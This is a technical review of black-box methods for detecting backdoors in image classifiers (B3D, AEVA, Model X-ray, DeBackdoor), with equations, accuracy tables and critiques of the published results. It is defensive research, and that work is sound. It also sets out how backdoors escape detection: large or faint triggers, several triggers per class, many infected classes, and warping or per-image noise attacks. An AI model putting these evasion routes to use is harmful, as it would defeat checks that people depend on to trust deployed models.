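Neural Cleanse allows any mask value between 0 and 1, so a stamp can be very faint and very wide. A mask with the value 0.02 at all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture has a norm of 20.48. The mask that caused the false alarm in the clean CIFAR-10 model discussed earlier had the same norm, and it was also faint and spread over a large area. A stamp like this resembles an adversarial perturbation, which can fool a clean model too.

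B3D can't use a faint stamp so easily, because giving every pixel a 2% chance of being on produces about 20 fully covered pixels in different places each time. These scattered pixels are unlikely to affect the model consistently. To lower the loss, the search has to find particular pixels that work when fully covered and raise their probabilities toward 1. A small norm therefore usually means a few solid pixels, as in a real patch trigger.

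In that clean model, B3D's mask for class 1 has a norm of 31.59, and the median over the ten classes is 42.2. The class's anomaly index, calculated from the published mask sizes, falls from 4.3 to 2.15. This is a big improvement, but 2.15 would still be a false alarm at the usual cutoff of 2. Dong and colleagues present only Neural Cleanse as wrong about this model, and they don't state their cutoff.

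Across 193 clean models in four sets, including a set with a different architecture described below, Neural Cleanse raised 11 false alarms, B3D-SS 7, TABOR 6 and B3D 3. Most of the difference comes from the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 models. Like Neural Cleanse, TABOR lets mask values vary between 0 and 1, so its lower total suggests that extra penalties can remove some of the same false alarms.

### Four outcomes and a strict recount

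A detector can flag the right model for the wrong reason, so Dong and colleagues divide the results into four cases:

- Case I: the model has a backdoor, and the detector names the true target class and no other.
- Case II: the model has a backdoor, and the detector names the true target class along with others.
- Case III: the detector flags a clean model, or names only wrong classes in a backdoored one.
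- Case IV: the detector passes the model, whether it is clean or backdoored.

The headline accuracy counts any flagged backdoored model as a success, including those in Case II and even those in Case III, where the detector named only innocent classes. Counting Case III models doesn't change the ResNet-18 results, because none of the backdoored ResNet-18 models fell into that case. It does raise the accuracy for the 200 CIFAR-10 models that Dong and colleagues also trained with another architecture, VGG-16. The headline figures for these models were 98.5% for Neural Cleanse, 97.0% for B3D and 97.5% for B3D-SS. They include as successes three, four and six models, respectively, in which the detector missed the true target.

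Under a stricter standard, a result is correct only if a backdoored model falls in Case I or a clean model is reported as clean. The paper doesn't report accuracy by this standard, so the strict figures below were calculated for this report from its published counts.

| Models | Neural Cleanse, headline | Strict | B3D, headline | Strict | B3D-SS, headline | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 95.0% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% | 88.0% |
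| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 98.5% | 90.0% | 97.0% | 81.0% | 97.5% | 68.5% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 100% | 71.5% | 100% | 66.3% | 100% | 65.7% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 96.0% | 95.5% | 96.0% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 92.0% |

With VGG-16, the strict count for B3D is 162 out of 200 models, made up of 49 clean models and 32, 41 and 40 backdoored ones for the three trigger sizes. The count for B3D-SS is 137, made up of 47 clean models and 25, 31 and 34 backdoored ones.

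With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the three detectors are within a point of one another, although B3D no longer leads. With VGG-16, working without gradients lowers the score by 9 points, and working without clean images lowers it by another 12.5. The headline figures do not show these drops. B3D-SS still identified the true target in 142 of the 150 backdoored VGG-16 models, but in 52 of them it also flagged at least one other class. Its masks for the target class were also large, averaging 9.2 for a one-pixel trigger, compared with 1.1 for B3D. Synthetic images apparently constrain the search less on this architecture.

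The strict count may be too harsh, because some of the extra classes could have real backdoors. In one CIFAR-10 model with target class 0, B3D also reported class 9, and Dong and colleagues confirmed that a small trigger for class 9 worked. They think poisoning the training data for one class can affect others.

The traffic-sign results support them. None of the detectors raised a false alarm on the 43 clean models, yet B3D flagged extra classes in 33 of the 43 models with a one-pixel trigger. If chance outliers were the cause, they should have appeared in the clean models too.

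Which count to use depends on what the defender will do next. A defender who only has to accept or reject the model can rely on the headline figures, but one who wants to keep using it needs to know the target class, and three suspected classes are less helpful than one.

### Other attacks and independent tests

B3D also detected all 50 CIFAR-10 models in which the attacker blended a 3×3 patch into the picture at 20% opacity, and 47 of 50 with a clean-label attack. B3D-SS detected all 100. Dong and colleagues tried a few harder cases on only one model each. In a model that had two backdoors with different target classes, B3D found both. In another that had two triggers for the same class, B3D flagged the model but recovered only one trigger.

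All of these triggers are small patches, and other researchers doubt that B3D can handle much else. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as effective mainly for patches. Popovic and colleagues tested B3D against WaNet, an attack that slightly warps the whole image, and it did better than chance only on MNIST, the simplest of their three datasets. This is to be expected, because WaNet warps every picture in the same way but the resulting color changes depend on the picture, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. B3D did better against LIRA, which adds faint noise tailored to each image, apparently because the LIRA models also respond to some fixed stamps.

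Popovic and colleagues' detector also beat B3D on models from the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition with patch and blended triggers. They suggest that B3D gets stuck in local minima, where no small change to the stamp helps even though a better stamp exists elsewhere. This is a reasonable concern for any search that follows a slope. They also suggest that B3D optimizes a less smooth measure of success than their detector does, but the published B3D uses cross-entropy on class probabilities, which is already smooth. Their version of B3D may have differed from the original, so the size of their detector's advantage is uncertain.

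They also point out that B3D's outlier test, like Neural Cleanse's, fails if the attacker gives every class its own target, for instance by shifting each label to the next, because many classes then have small masks.

### Rejecting inputs that carry the trigger

After finding a backdoor in a white-box model, the defender can retrain the model to remove it. A customer with only an API can't, but they can refuse to trust predictions for suspicious inputs. Dong and colleagues use the recovered trigger to recognize these. For each input x, they compare the model's output before and after adding the recovered trigger:

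S(x) = D_KL( f(x) ‖ f(x′) )

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. For a clean picture of a ship, the model outputs "ship" at first and the target class once the recovered trigger is added, so S is large. If the picture already carries the attacker's trigger, the model outputs the target class both times and S is close to zero. The defender rejects inputs with a low S. The recovered trigger doesn't have to match the attacker's, as long as it activates the backdoor.

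The table shows the AUC, which here is the probability that a clean input has a higher S than a triggered one. It also includes STRIP, which doesn't need a recovered trigger, for comparison.

| Source of the trigger | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | Ten-class ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.981 |
| B3D | 0.996 | 0.995 | 0.981 |
| B3D-SS | 0.986 | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| None (STRIP) | 0.933 | 0.494 | 0.713 |

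For this purpose, a trigger recovered without gradients or clean images is almost as good as one recovered with both.

However, a clean picture that belongs to the target class should also have a low S, because the model outputs that class with or without the trigger. In a balanced ten-class dataset, this applies to a tenth of all clean pictures. If S couldn't distinguish them from triggered ones at all, the AUC would be about 0.95 at best. The reported values are higher, so either the test left these pictures out or the trigger makes the model noticeably more confident even when the class stays the same. It is unclear from the paper which explanation is correct. If the test left them out, the filter would reject many of a customer's genuine target-class pictures.

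The filter also shouldn't run on a model that has no backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that the AUCs of two other input filters, TeCo and SCALE-UP, fell from 0.81 and 0.79 on a model with a BadNets backdoor to 0.45 and 0.51 on a clean one, which is no better than guessing. They therefore recommend inspecting the model first and filtering inputs only if the inspection finds a backdoor. B3D's filter needs a recovered trigger, so it already follows that order. But after a false alarm on a clean model, it would reject genuine images of the class wrongly identified as the target. It also adds a second query to every prediction.

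## AEVA: detection when the model returns only a label

B3D needs a probability for every class, but many deployed models return only the name of the most likely one. AEVA ("adversarial extreme value analysis"), which Guo and colleagues presented at ICLR 2022, needs only this label. It finds a separate change for each image, rather than one stamp that works on many, and checks whether most of that change falls on a few pixels, as it should if the model responds to a small trigger.

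### Why B3D's estimate fails with labels

B3D learns from differences in loss between its random stamps. A defender who sees only labels could use a cruder loss, such as 0 when the model outputs the candidate class and 1 otherwise. But early in the search, hardly any random stamp changes a label to the candidate class, so the stamps usually all have the same loss and B3D's gradient estimate is just an average of random draws.

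Labels are more informative near a decision boundary, where two classes have equal probability. A tiny change there can switch the label, so the defender can try several changes and see which ones lead toward the candidate class. Guo and colleagues note that a label-only version of the Neural Cleanse search would need every stamped image to be close to the boundary. This is hard with one shared stamp, because a stamp that brings an image of a ship to the boundary may leave an image of a frog far from it. AEVA instead moves each image to the boundary separately.

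### Replacing the stamp with a perturbation

AEVA writes μ = m · p for what a stamp with mask m and pattern p adds to an image x, which turns the stamping formula into

x′ = x + μ − m · x

The last term, m · x, is the part of the picture that the stamp covers. Dropping it leaves x + μ, a picture with an ordinary additive perturbation.

Guo and colleagues justify dropping the term by bounding its effect on the loss. If the slope of the loss with respect to any pixel value is at most C, and pixel values lie between 0 and 1, then dropping m · x changes the loss by at most C times the number of masked pixels. This gives

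average of ℓ(c, f(x′)) ≤ average of ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + C · ‖μ‖₀

where ‖μ‖₀ is the number of nonzero values in μ. Minimizing such a count exactly is NP-hard, so they use the L1 norm instead:

minimize Σ over x of ℓ(c, f(x + μ)) + λ · ‖μ‖₁

This is the objective for a sparse adversarial perturbation, and attackers already had ways to find adversarial perturbations from labels alone.

The bound gives AEVA only weak support. It counts masked pixels by the nonzero values in μ, but a black trigger pixel has a pattern value of zero and adds nothing to μ. If the trigger is an entirely black square, μ is zero everywhere and the inequality can fail. More seriously, the bound concerns one μ shared by all the images, whereas AEVA's algorithm solves for each image separately. Clean models also have small perturbations for single images, so AEVA has to rely on the perturbation's shape.

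### Moving an image to the boundary

AEVA borrows its search from an attack on ordinary classifiers by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*. The defender takes an image x from some other class and an image x_t that the model assigns to the candidate class c, and mixes them:

(1 − α) · x + α · x_t

The mixture goes from the original picture at α = 0 to x_t, the picture from class c, at α = 1. The label switches to c somewhere in between, and the defender finds that point by binary search, which halves the remaining interval with each query. If the model assigns the mixture at α = 0.5 to class c, the defender tries 0.25 next, and otherwise 0.75. Any picture that the model assigns to c could serve as x_t, but Guo and colleagues used real images of the class.

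The binary search has to be very precise. In the version of the attack that minimizes the L2 norm, Jianbo Chen and colleagues stop when the interval is shorter than d^(−3/2), where d is the number of color values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image, with d = 3,072, that threshold is about one part in 170,000, which takes 18 queries to reach.

This happens because a random change in so many dimensions runs almost parallel to the boundary. A random step of length δ typically moves a CIFAR-10 picture only about δ/55 toward or away from the boundary. If the picture lies a tenth of δ from the boundary, their formula implies that fewer than one random step in ten million crosses it, so in practice every query returns the same label. At a hundredth of δ, about 29% of the steps cross.

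### Estimating the gradient from signs

Once the image is at the boundary, the defender tries N small random changes δu_i. Each gets a sign S_i, which is +1 if the model returns class c and −1 if it returns any other class. With S̄ as the average sign, the gradient estimate is

(1/N) Σ over i of (S_i − S̄) · u_i

The sum adds the changes that lead into class c and subtracts the others, so it tends to point across the boundary into c. AEVA uses 200 random changes for each estimate and sets δ to 0.01.

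Subtracting S̄ is the baseline correction that B3D lacks. Suppose the image is slightly too far inside class c and all 200 queries return c. Identical labels give no information about direction, so the estimate should be zero, and subtracting S̄ makes it zero. Without the subtraction, the estimate would be the average of 200 random changes, which points in a random direction. Jianbo Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline reduces the noise whenever the signs are uneven enough.

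They also prove that, at the boundary, the expected value of the estimate points in the direction of the true gradient as δ approaches zero. A single estimate is much less accurate. By a rough calculation, its cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.2 with 200 random changes in 3,072 dimensions, and about 0.1 for a 64×64 color image.

The search therefore needs many rounds. In each round, *HopSkipJumpAttack* moves the image in the estimated direction, further into class c. Another binary search then moves it back toward the original image until it reaches the boundary again. The perturbation μ is the difference between the final image and the original.

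AEVA divides each gradient estimate by its L1 norm to keep the L1 norm of μ small. This rescales the estimate without changing its direction, so it can't make the perturbation sparser. If the perturbation is concentrated on a few pixels, the model must be the cause.

The search also sends hundreds of nearly identical pictures. Jianbo Chen and colleagues warn that an online service may treat such queries as fraud and block them, which would stop an honest inspector as well as an attacker.

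### The peak and the anomaly index

AEVA divides the absolute values in μ by their total, so that they add up to 1. The largest resulting value is the adversarial peak. Counting each pixel as one value, a perturbation spread evenly over all 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 picture would have a peak of about 0.001, while one spread evenly over a 4×4 trigger would have a peak of 1/16, or 0.0625.

Some images have a low peak even in a backdoored model, so AEVA uses many images. For each candidate class, it takes 40 images from each of the other classes, keeps the highest peak within each of those classes, and adds up these maxima to get the candidate's score. AEVA then computes the usual anomaly index, but it flags unusually high scores instead of low ones, and its threshold is 4 instead of 2.

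The page for the published code, *Detecting Backdoors in Black-box Neural Networks via Adversarial Extreme Value Analysis* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022), lists the scores for a CIFAR-10 model with a backdoor into class 0:

| Class | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.145 | 0.082 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.062 | 0.065 | 0.053 | 0.069 | 0.093 | 0.074 |
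| Anomaly index | 8.4 | 1.6 | −0.6 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.3 | −1.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |

The median score is 0.0671 and the scaled MAD is 0.0093. Class 0 lies 0.0782 above the median, so its index is about 8.4. Class 8 is clean, but its index of 2.7 would cause a false alarm at a threshold of 2.

Guo and colleagues chose the threshold of 4 by testing a separate set of backdoored and clean models. A defender without such a set has to assume that the value suits their model, as with DL-TND's threshold.

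AEVA's published results suggest that it suits models with many classes better than models with few. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a threshold of 4 would cause a false alarm in about 0.03% of clean models with 10 classes, 0.3% with 100 classes and 0.6% with 200. The published percentages imply that AEVA falsely flagged 11 of 240 clean CIFAR-10 models (4.6%), 6 of 240 for CIFAR-100 (2.5%) and 2 of 240 for TinyImageNet (0.8%). Only the last figure is close to the prediction. With only ten scores, the MAD is a rough measure of spread, and when it is too small, an ordinary class looks like an outlier.

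### What the proofs cover

Guo and colleagues prove two results about why the perturbation should fall on the trigger's pixels. The simpler one is about a linear model, which computes a weighted sum of the pixel values. For this model, the share of the perturbation outside the trigger area approaches zero as the attacker adds more poisoned images to the training data.

A made-up example with two pixels shows how this works. The first pixel is ordinary and has the value +1 or −1, and a clean image's label equals this value. The second pixel belongs to the trigger. It is 0 in clean images and 1 in poisoned ones, which are always labeled 1. With N clean images and M poisoned ones, least squares gives the trigger pixel a weight of 1 and the ordinary pixel a weight of N / (N + M). The slope of the loss for each pixel is proportional to its weight, so the perturbation divides between the pixels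 in the same ratio.

If 10% of the images are poisoned, the ordinary pixel's weight is 0.9, and 47% of the perturbation falls outside the trigger. If 90% are poisoned, the weight is 0.1, and 9% falls outside. This share approaches zero only as poisoned images come to make up nearly all of the training data. In the limit, the model gives the ordinary pixel no weight and can't classify clean images, so it would fail a basic accuracy test. The attacks in AEVA's experiments poisoned about 10% of the training data.

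The proof also leaves out the size penalty λ · ‖μ‖₁. With the penalty, the best perturbation for a linear model changes only the pixel with the largest weight, if that pixel can change freely. The peak would then be 1 whether or not the model has a backdoor, so it couldn't be used to detect one. AEVA may therefore depend on its search not finding the sparsest perturbation.

The other result is about kernel regression, which predicts an image's label from the labels of similar training images. Here too, as the number of poisoned images grows without limit, the expected perturbation outside the trigger area approaches zero. But pixels there can still change in individual images, because increases in some images can cancel decreases in others. In one case of the proof, every pixel outside the trigger area moves to its average value over the dataset, which is a big change for most images. Guo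 and colleagues consider this case rare.

The AEVA paper includes kernel regression because infinitely wide neural networks behave like a kernel method, but it offers only the hope that the result sheds light on real networks. The evidence for deep networks is experimental. The paper uses a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10 with a 4×4 trigger that had an attack success rate of 99.87%. In the plotted example, the perturbation for the target class has a sharp peak and the one for a clean class does not.

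### The argument for using several images

Infected classes don't always produce an unusually high peak. Guo and colleagues sampled 1,000 perturbations for infected classes and 1,000 for clean ones, and about 47% of the infected peaks were no higher than the highest clean peak. They attribute this to images that are easy to misclassify with or without a backdoor.

With one image, a test that uses the highest clean peak as its cutoff would thus miss the backdoor 47% of the time. With six images, it misses only if all six peaks are low, and the paper puts the chance of that at

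0.47⁶ ≈ 0.01

This multiplication assumes that the images are independent, meaning that a low peak for one doesn't make a low peak for the next more likely. Randomly chosen images would satisfy this assumption if the rate were 47% in every backdoored model, but the rate could vary between models. If it were 14% in half of them and 80% in the other half, the average would still be 47%, but the chance of six low peaks would be (0.14⁶ + 0.80⁶) / 2, or about 13%. The 1,000 samples appear to come from a single model and a single trigger, so they don't show how much the rate varies.

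AEVA's test results also suggest that the calculation is too optimistic. The detector uses 40 images from each class, and 0.47⁴⁰ is less than one in a trillion. Yet AEVA got 8 of the 60 CIFAR-10 models with BadNets backdoors wrong. In some of these, it may have flagged an uninfected class along with the target, which Guo and colleagues count as an error.

The finished detector doesn't use the cutoff in this argument, either. It compares a model's classes with one another, and taking the highest of 40 peaks raises the clean classes' scores too. The calculation is a good reason to use more than one image, but it doesn't predict AEVA's error rate.

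### Accuracy against Neural Cleanse and DL-TND

For each of three datasets, Guo and colleagues trained 240 backdoored and 240 clean models, divided among five ResNet and DenseNet architectures. They used each of four attacks on 60 of the backdoored models. BadNets uses a solid 4×4 square, and the "watermark" attack blends a square of the same size into the picture at 10% opacity. The other two are a clean-label attack and one with a less visible trigger.

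No earlier detector worked with labels alone, so the AEVA paper compares its method with two white-box methods, Neural Cleanse and DL-TND. DL-TND tests whether a change shared across images activates the same neurons as changes made to individual images. The table shows the percentage of models that each detector classified correctly. The averages are calculated from the published results for the four attacks.

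| Dataset and attack | Neural Cleanse | DL-TND | AEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes), BadNets | 95.0% | 99.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10, average of four attacks | 95.2% | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes), BadNets | 95.8% | 99.1% | 95.4% |
| CIFAR-100, average of four attacks | 95.4% | 99.6% | 97.0% |
| TinyImageNet (200 classes), BadNets | 91.6% | 99.1% | 97.9% |
| TinyImageNet, average of four attacks | 94.8% | 99.3% | 98.0% |

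(The 91.5% may be a misprint for 91.05%. Most of AEVA's published accuracies equal the average of its success rates on backdoored and clean models, and here that average is 91.05%.)

DL-TND was the most accurate throughout. AEVA did slightly worse than Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 but better on TinyImageNet, even though it uses only labels. A likely reason is that TinyImageNet has more classes. Each class's score adds up maxima from 199 other classes instead of nine, which averages out much of the noise, and the outlier test has 200 scores to compare. AEVA's tuned threshold doesn't explain its lead on TinyImageNet, because its AUC for BadNets, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was also higher (0.988 against 0.956).

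The comparison can't show how much accuracy AEVA loses by working without the model's gradients, because AEVA also replaces Neural Cleanse's measure of mask size with the peak. Running AEVA's test with exact gradients on the same models would separate the two effects, but the paper reports no accuracy for that version.

### How much clean data AEVA needs

Forty images per class means 400 images for CIFAR-10 and 8,000 for TinyImageNet. On TinyImageNet, AEVA needed about 32 images per class to reach its best accuracy.

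A defender may also have no images for some classes. Guo and colleagues tested 60 backdoored TinyImageNet models and still detected most of the backdoors with images from only 8 of the 200 classes. The anomaly indices fall when few classes are available, so AEVA missed some backdoors but never flagged a clean model. A pass is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean when the defender has images for only a few classes.

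### Backdoors that escape it

AEVA's most obvious weakness is large triggers, which spread the perturbation over more pixels and lower its peak. A perturbation spread evenly over a 4×4 trigger has a peak of 0.0625, compared with 0.005 for a 14×14 trigger. On TinyImageNet, AEVA's accuracy on backdoored models stayed at or above 71.7% for triggers smaller than 14×14 pixels, but it couldn't identify the target class for large triggers. A 14×14 trigger covers 4.8% of a 64×64 image. Neural Cleanse had a similar limit on 32×32 images, where a trigger of that size covers 19%.

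Guo and colleagues reply that people would notice a large solid trigger, and that a large faint one makes the model oversensitive to noise. They tested the second claim on CIFAR-10 with triggers at 10% opacity. When the trigger covered the whole picture, slight random noise changed the model's answer on 67.8% of clean images, compared with 0.2% for a model without a backdoor. With a 16×16 trigger, which covers a quarter of the picture, the figure fell to 6.4%. Users probably wouldn't notice that level of sensitivity, but a defender could detect it with a separate noise test, which AEVA doesn't include.

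An attacker can also plant backdoors in several classes. On CIFAR-10 models with a 2×2 trigger for each infected class, Guo and colleagues report that AEVA works when fewer than three of the ten classes are infected, with a detection accuracy of at least 78.3%. With three or more, the outlier test fails, as it does in Neural Cleanse. Evading detection this way is harder on a model with many classes. In TinyImageNet models, infecting more than 14 of the 200 classes (only 7%) already lowered accuracy on clean images by about three percentage points.

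Using several triggers for a *single* class is easier for the attacker. The table shows AEVA's accuracy on TinyImageNet models that have two or three triggers for the same class, each a 4×4 square in a different place.

| Triggers for the target class | Highest value as the peak | Sum of the five highest values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| 3 | 48.3% | 88.3% |

Guo and colleagues think several triggers make the perturbation less concentrated. Summing the five highest values restores most of the accuracy, and they report that it doesn't affect the results for clean classes. However, they introduced this change after seeing the original version fail, and they don't say how well it works on models with one trigger. An attacker could respond with more triggers, although four or more reduced the model's accuracy on clean images by at least 3.7 percentage points.

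The shape of the trigger matters less. AEVA correctly classified 90% to 93% of TinyImageNet models with three other trigger shapes. It also detected all ten CIFAR-10 models in which the attacker used three triggers made of scattered pixels.

Popovic and colleagues point out that AEVA, like B3D, focuses on patch triggers and assumes that the trigger sends every image to the same class. Guo and colleagues exclude triggers that change the style of the whole image, and they tested no images larger than 64×64 pixels. AEVA's perturbations would probably be much noisier on full-size ImageNet images, because *HopSkipJumpAttack* hadn't converged on them after 25,000 queries for one image.

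### A map instead of a trigger

Neural Cleanse and B3D give the defender a trigger to test on other images. AEVA gives a suspected class and a set of perturbations that together show where the trigger probably goes. Each perturbation only has to work on the image for which the search found it, so it may do nothing to other images. The defender therefore can't measure a trigger's ASR to confirm the backdoor or catch a mistakenly flagged class, and can't filter inputs as B3D allows.

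Not all later label-only detectors estimate gradients. *Model X-ray* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) queries the model at a grid of points on the plane through three clean images and colors each point by the returned label. The grid extends well beyond the images. In a clean model, the classes of the three images cover large areas. In a backdoored model, these areas shrink and the target class tends to surround them. Su and colleagues suggest that this happens because the backdoor creates a shortcut to the target class, so even a modest change to an image can make the model return that class.

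*Model X-ray* uses two measures of the effect, the share of the map that belongs to the three images' own classes and the Rényi entropy of the areas, which is low when one class dominates. With the default setting, ten equal areas give an entropy of 2.30, while a map with one class covering 80% gives about 0.25. If the model has a single target class, that class should have the largest area.

Su and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks, including LIRA, which uses image-specific noise, and report better results than existing detectors. The method still needs clean images from every class, and it reveals even less about the trigger than AEVA does because it never searches for one.

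## DeBackdoor and REStore: random search over possible triggers

B3D and AEVA both use random changes to estimate a gradient, then follow it. DeBackdoor and REStore skip the estimate and instead change candidate triggers at random, keep the changes that work and repeat. DeBackdoor, which Popovic and colleagues presented at USENIX Security in August 2025, improves one candidate at a time and needs class probabilities. REStore (Le Roux, Kallas and Furon, 2024) improves a population of candidates, and one version needs only labels.

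### Templates for five kinds of trigger

A random search over every possible change to an image would take far too long. The defender in Popovic and colleagues' scenario also has no triggered images or known backdoored models to learn from. DeBackdoor therefore starts from general descriptions of known attacks. Each description is a template, and the search varies only the template's free parameters:

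- Patch: the location, size, shape and pattern of a solid block of pixels.
- Blend: a pattern mixed into the whole picture, and its strength at each pixel.
- Filter: an effect on the whole picture, such as inverted colors or a vintage-photograph look.
- Warp: a small grid of random shifts, between 3×3 and 6×6 points, which the program enlarges to the size of the picture and uses to bend it.
- Learned noise: a faint noise pattern with a tight limit on its strength.

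A template that suits the attack can make a hard search easy. B3D's mask and pattern can't reproduce the warping attack WaNet, but a search over warping grids involves at most 72 numbers (two for each of 36 points), compared with 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image.

The noise template only approximates the triggers of the LIRA attack. LIRA trains a network that produces different noise for each image, whereas DeBackdoor looks for one fixed pattern that works on all of them.

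### A success rate that changes smoothly

DeBackdoor searches for the trigger with the highest attack success rate (ASR). But the ordinary ASR often stays the same when a trigger improves slightly, and with 32 images it changes only in steps of about three percentage points.

Popovic and colleagues replace it with a continuous ASR (cASR), based on how close the model is to choosing the target class t:

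δ(x) = σ_t(x′) − max over i ≠ t of σ_i(x′)

cASR = (1/b) Σ over x in V of 1 / (1 + e^(−λ · δ(x)))

V is a batch of b clean images, x′ is the image with the trigger, and σ_i is the model's probability for class i. The margin δ is positive when the model outputs the target class and negative when it outputs another. The formula converts each margin to a number between 0 and 1 and averages the results. cASR equals the ordinary ASR when λ is infinite and is 0.5 for every trigger when λ is 0.

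Suppose the classifier gives a stop sign stamped with the trigger a probability of 0.90 for "stop" and 0.05 for the target class. A small change to the trigger moves these to 0.70 and 0.25. The predicted label is still "stop", so the ordinary ASR stays the same. But δ rises from −0.85 to −0.45, and with λ = 5 the image's contribution to cASR rises from 0.01 to 0.10.

A defender can't compute this score from labels alone, because they show only the sign of δ, which is just enough to compute the ordinary ASR. Hwang and Seok likewise describe DeBackdoor's objective as based on probabilities.

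The published settings don't quite fit the formula. Popovic and colleagues report that λ = 0.6 works best, with cASR values of up to 99.9%. But a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so with λ = 0.6 the cASR can't exceed 1 / (1 + e^(−0.6)), or about 65%. Perhaps their program uses logits, whose differences have no upper limit. The cASR could still be computed from class probabilities, because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

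### One step of simulated annealing

The search method is simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate in order to escape a dead end. Suppose the current candidate is a small patch near the top left corner with a cASR of 0.40. One step goes as follows:

1. The program makes a neighboring trigger by changing one thing at random. For a patch, it changes a pixel value, moves the patch or alters its shape.
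2. It applies the new trigger to the batch of clean images, queries the model and computes the cASR.
3. If the new cASR is above 0.40, the new trigger replaces the old one. If it is lower, the new trigger still replaces the old one with probability p. Otherwise the program discards it.

In standard simulated annealing, p = e^(ΔC/T), where ΔC is the change in score (negative for a worse trigger) and T is the temperature. DeBackdoor lowers the temperature over s steps according to

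T = ε · ( 1/(k + ε) − 1/(s + ε) )

where k is the current step and ε controls how slowly the temperature falls. With s = 10,000 and, for illustration, ε = 100, the standard rule gives these chances of accepting a trigger whose cASR is 0.02 lower:

| Step | Temperature | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.490 | 96% |
| 1,000 | 0.081 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 0.0097 | 13% |
| 9,000 | 0.0011 | about 1 in 100 million |

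The search accepts almost any change to the trigger at first and only improvements by the end. Hill climbing accepts only improvements from the start, so it gets stuck on a patch in the wrong corner if that patch fools the classifier on a few images and every small change makes it worse.

Popovic and colleagues cite proofs that simulated annealing eventually finds the best possible solution. These proofs assume unlimited search time, so they don't show that 10,000 steps are enough for a particular model.

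DeBackdoor runs a separate search for each class and normally reports a backdoor if any trigger reaches a cASR above 95%. Because it doesn't compare classes with one another, it can still work when many classes are infected, unlike the anomaly index.

### When the target depends on the original class

If an attacker gives each class its own target, no single target class is correct for a batch of images from different classes. The general formula for cASR replaces t with φ(y), the target for an image whose true class is y, but the defender doesn't know φ.

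Popovic and colleagues solve this by filling the batch with images from a single source class. These images all have the same target, so the ordinary search works. The defender tries different pairs of source and target classes and keeps the pair with the highest cASR. The same approach works for a backdoor that affects only one source class, though the defender may have to try every class as the source.

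A model that recognizes 43 traffic signs has 43 × 42 = 1,806 ordered pairs of classes to search, instead of 43 single classes. In Popovic and colleagues' timings for traffic-sign models, searching the patch, blend, warp and noise templates took about 129 seconds per class on one graphics card. At that rate, searching all 43 classes takes about an hour and a half and searching all the pairs takes about 65 hours, although the searches can run in parallel.

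It also takes more data. If each batch still has 32 images, the defender needs 32 labeled images of every source class, or 1,376 for the traffic signs, which is more than the "few" clean samples assumed in the original scenario.

### Detection results by type of trigger

Popovic and colleagues tested DeBackdoor on about 5,400 clean and backdoored models in three groups. The first 2,000 came from the Trojan Detection Challenge and had patch or blended triggers. DeBackdoor separated clean from backdoored models perfectly (AUC 1.0) in every group except MNIST models with patches, where the AUC was 0.9. It also beat all 39 entries in the competition, including a winning entry trained on the weights of 1,000 example models.

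The exception shows why a patch search needs a size limit. Some of the MNIST triggers were 10×10 pixels, or 13% of the picture. A patch that large can make one digit look like another, so even a clean model may assign most of the stamped pictures to one class. Every wrong guess about the target was class 8, presumably because a few strokes turn many digits into an 8.

Another 1,700 models included the WaNet and LIRA attacks. The table gives the average cASR, in percent, of the best triggers that DeBackdoor found.

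| Template and models | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warp, clean models | 28.8 | 46.9 | 48.1 |
| Warp, WaNet with one target | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| Warp, WaNet with a target per class | 97.8 | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| Noise, clean models | 15.8 | 10.2 | 16.0 |
| Noise, LIRA with one target | 75.0 | 93.4 | 98.6 |
| Noise, LIRA with a target per class | 67.8 | 59.3 | 97.5 |

The AUC was 1.0 in all of these tests, while B3D and AEVA did worse on most of them. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, though, and the usual cutoff of 95% would miss many of the LIRA models. Popovic and colleagues recommend a lower cutoff when a template only approximates the attack. But in their scenario the defender has no other clean or backdoored models, and so has little basis for deciding whether a score of 60% is suspicious.

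The results for a separate target per class have another weakness. The published averages for clean models are identical, to the last digit, to those for one target. This suggests that the researchers didn't search the clean models again with images from single source classes. That search should raise their scores, because a trigger has less varied content to override and the defender takes the highest score from many pairs. The perfect AUC may therefore be too optimistic.

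The remaining 1,700 models came from the training code of the data-free detector FreeEagle. Here are the percentages of backdoored models that DeBackdoor detected, with at most 4% false alarms in each test:

| Model and dataset | Patch | Blend | Filter | Patch, one source class | Blend, one source class | Filter, one source class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
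| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 100 | 90 | 100 | 88 | 97 | 100 |
| GoogLeNet, traffic signs | 100 | 98 | 96 | 100 | 76 | 74 |
| ResNet-50, 20-class ImageNet | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

These tests do include clean models for the attacks on one source class, so they are better evidence that the search by source class works. On the traffic-sign models, which were the hardest, FreeEagle detected 84% of the filter triggers limited to one source class and DeBackdoor detected 74%, but DeBackdoor did better on most other tests. Popovic and colleagues took most of the figures for the other detectors from the FreeEagle paper, so the detectors may not have been tested on the same models.

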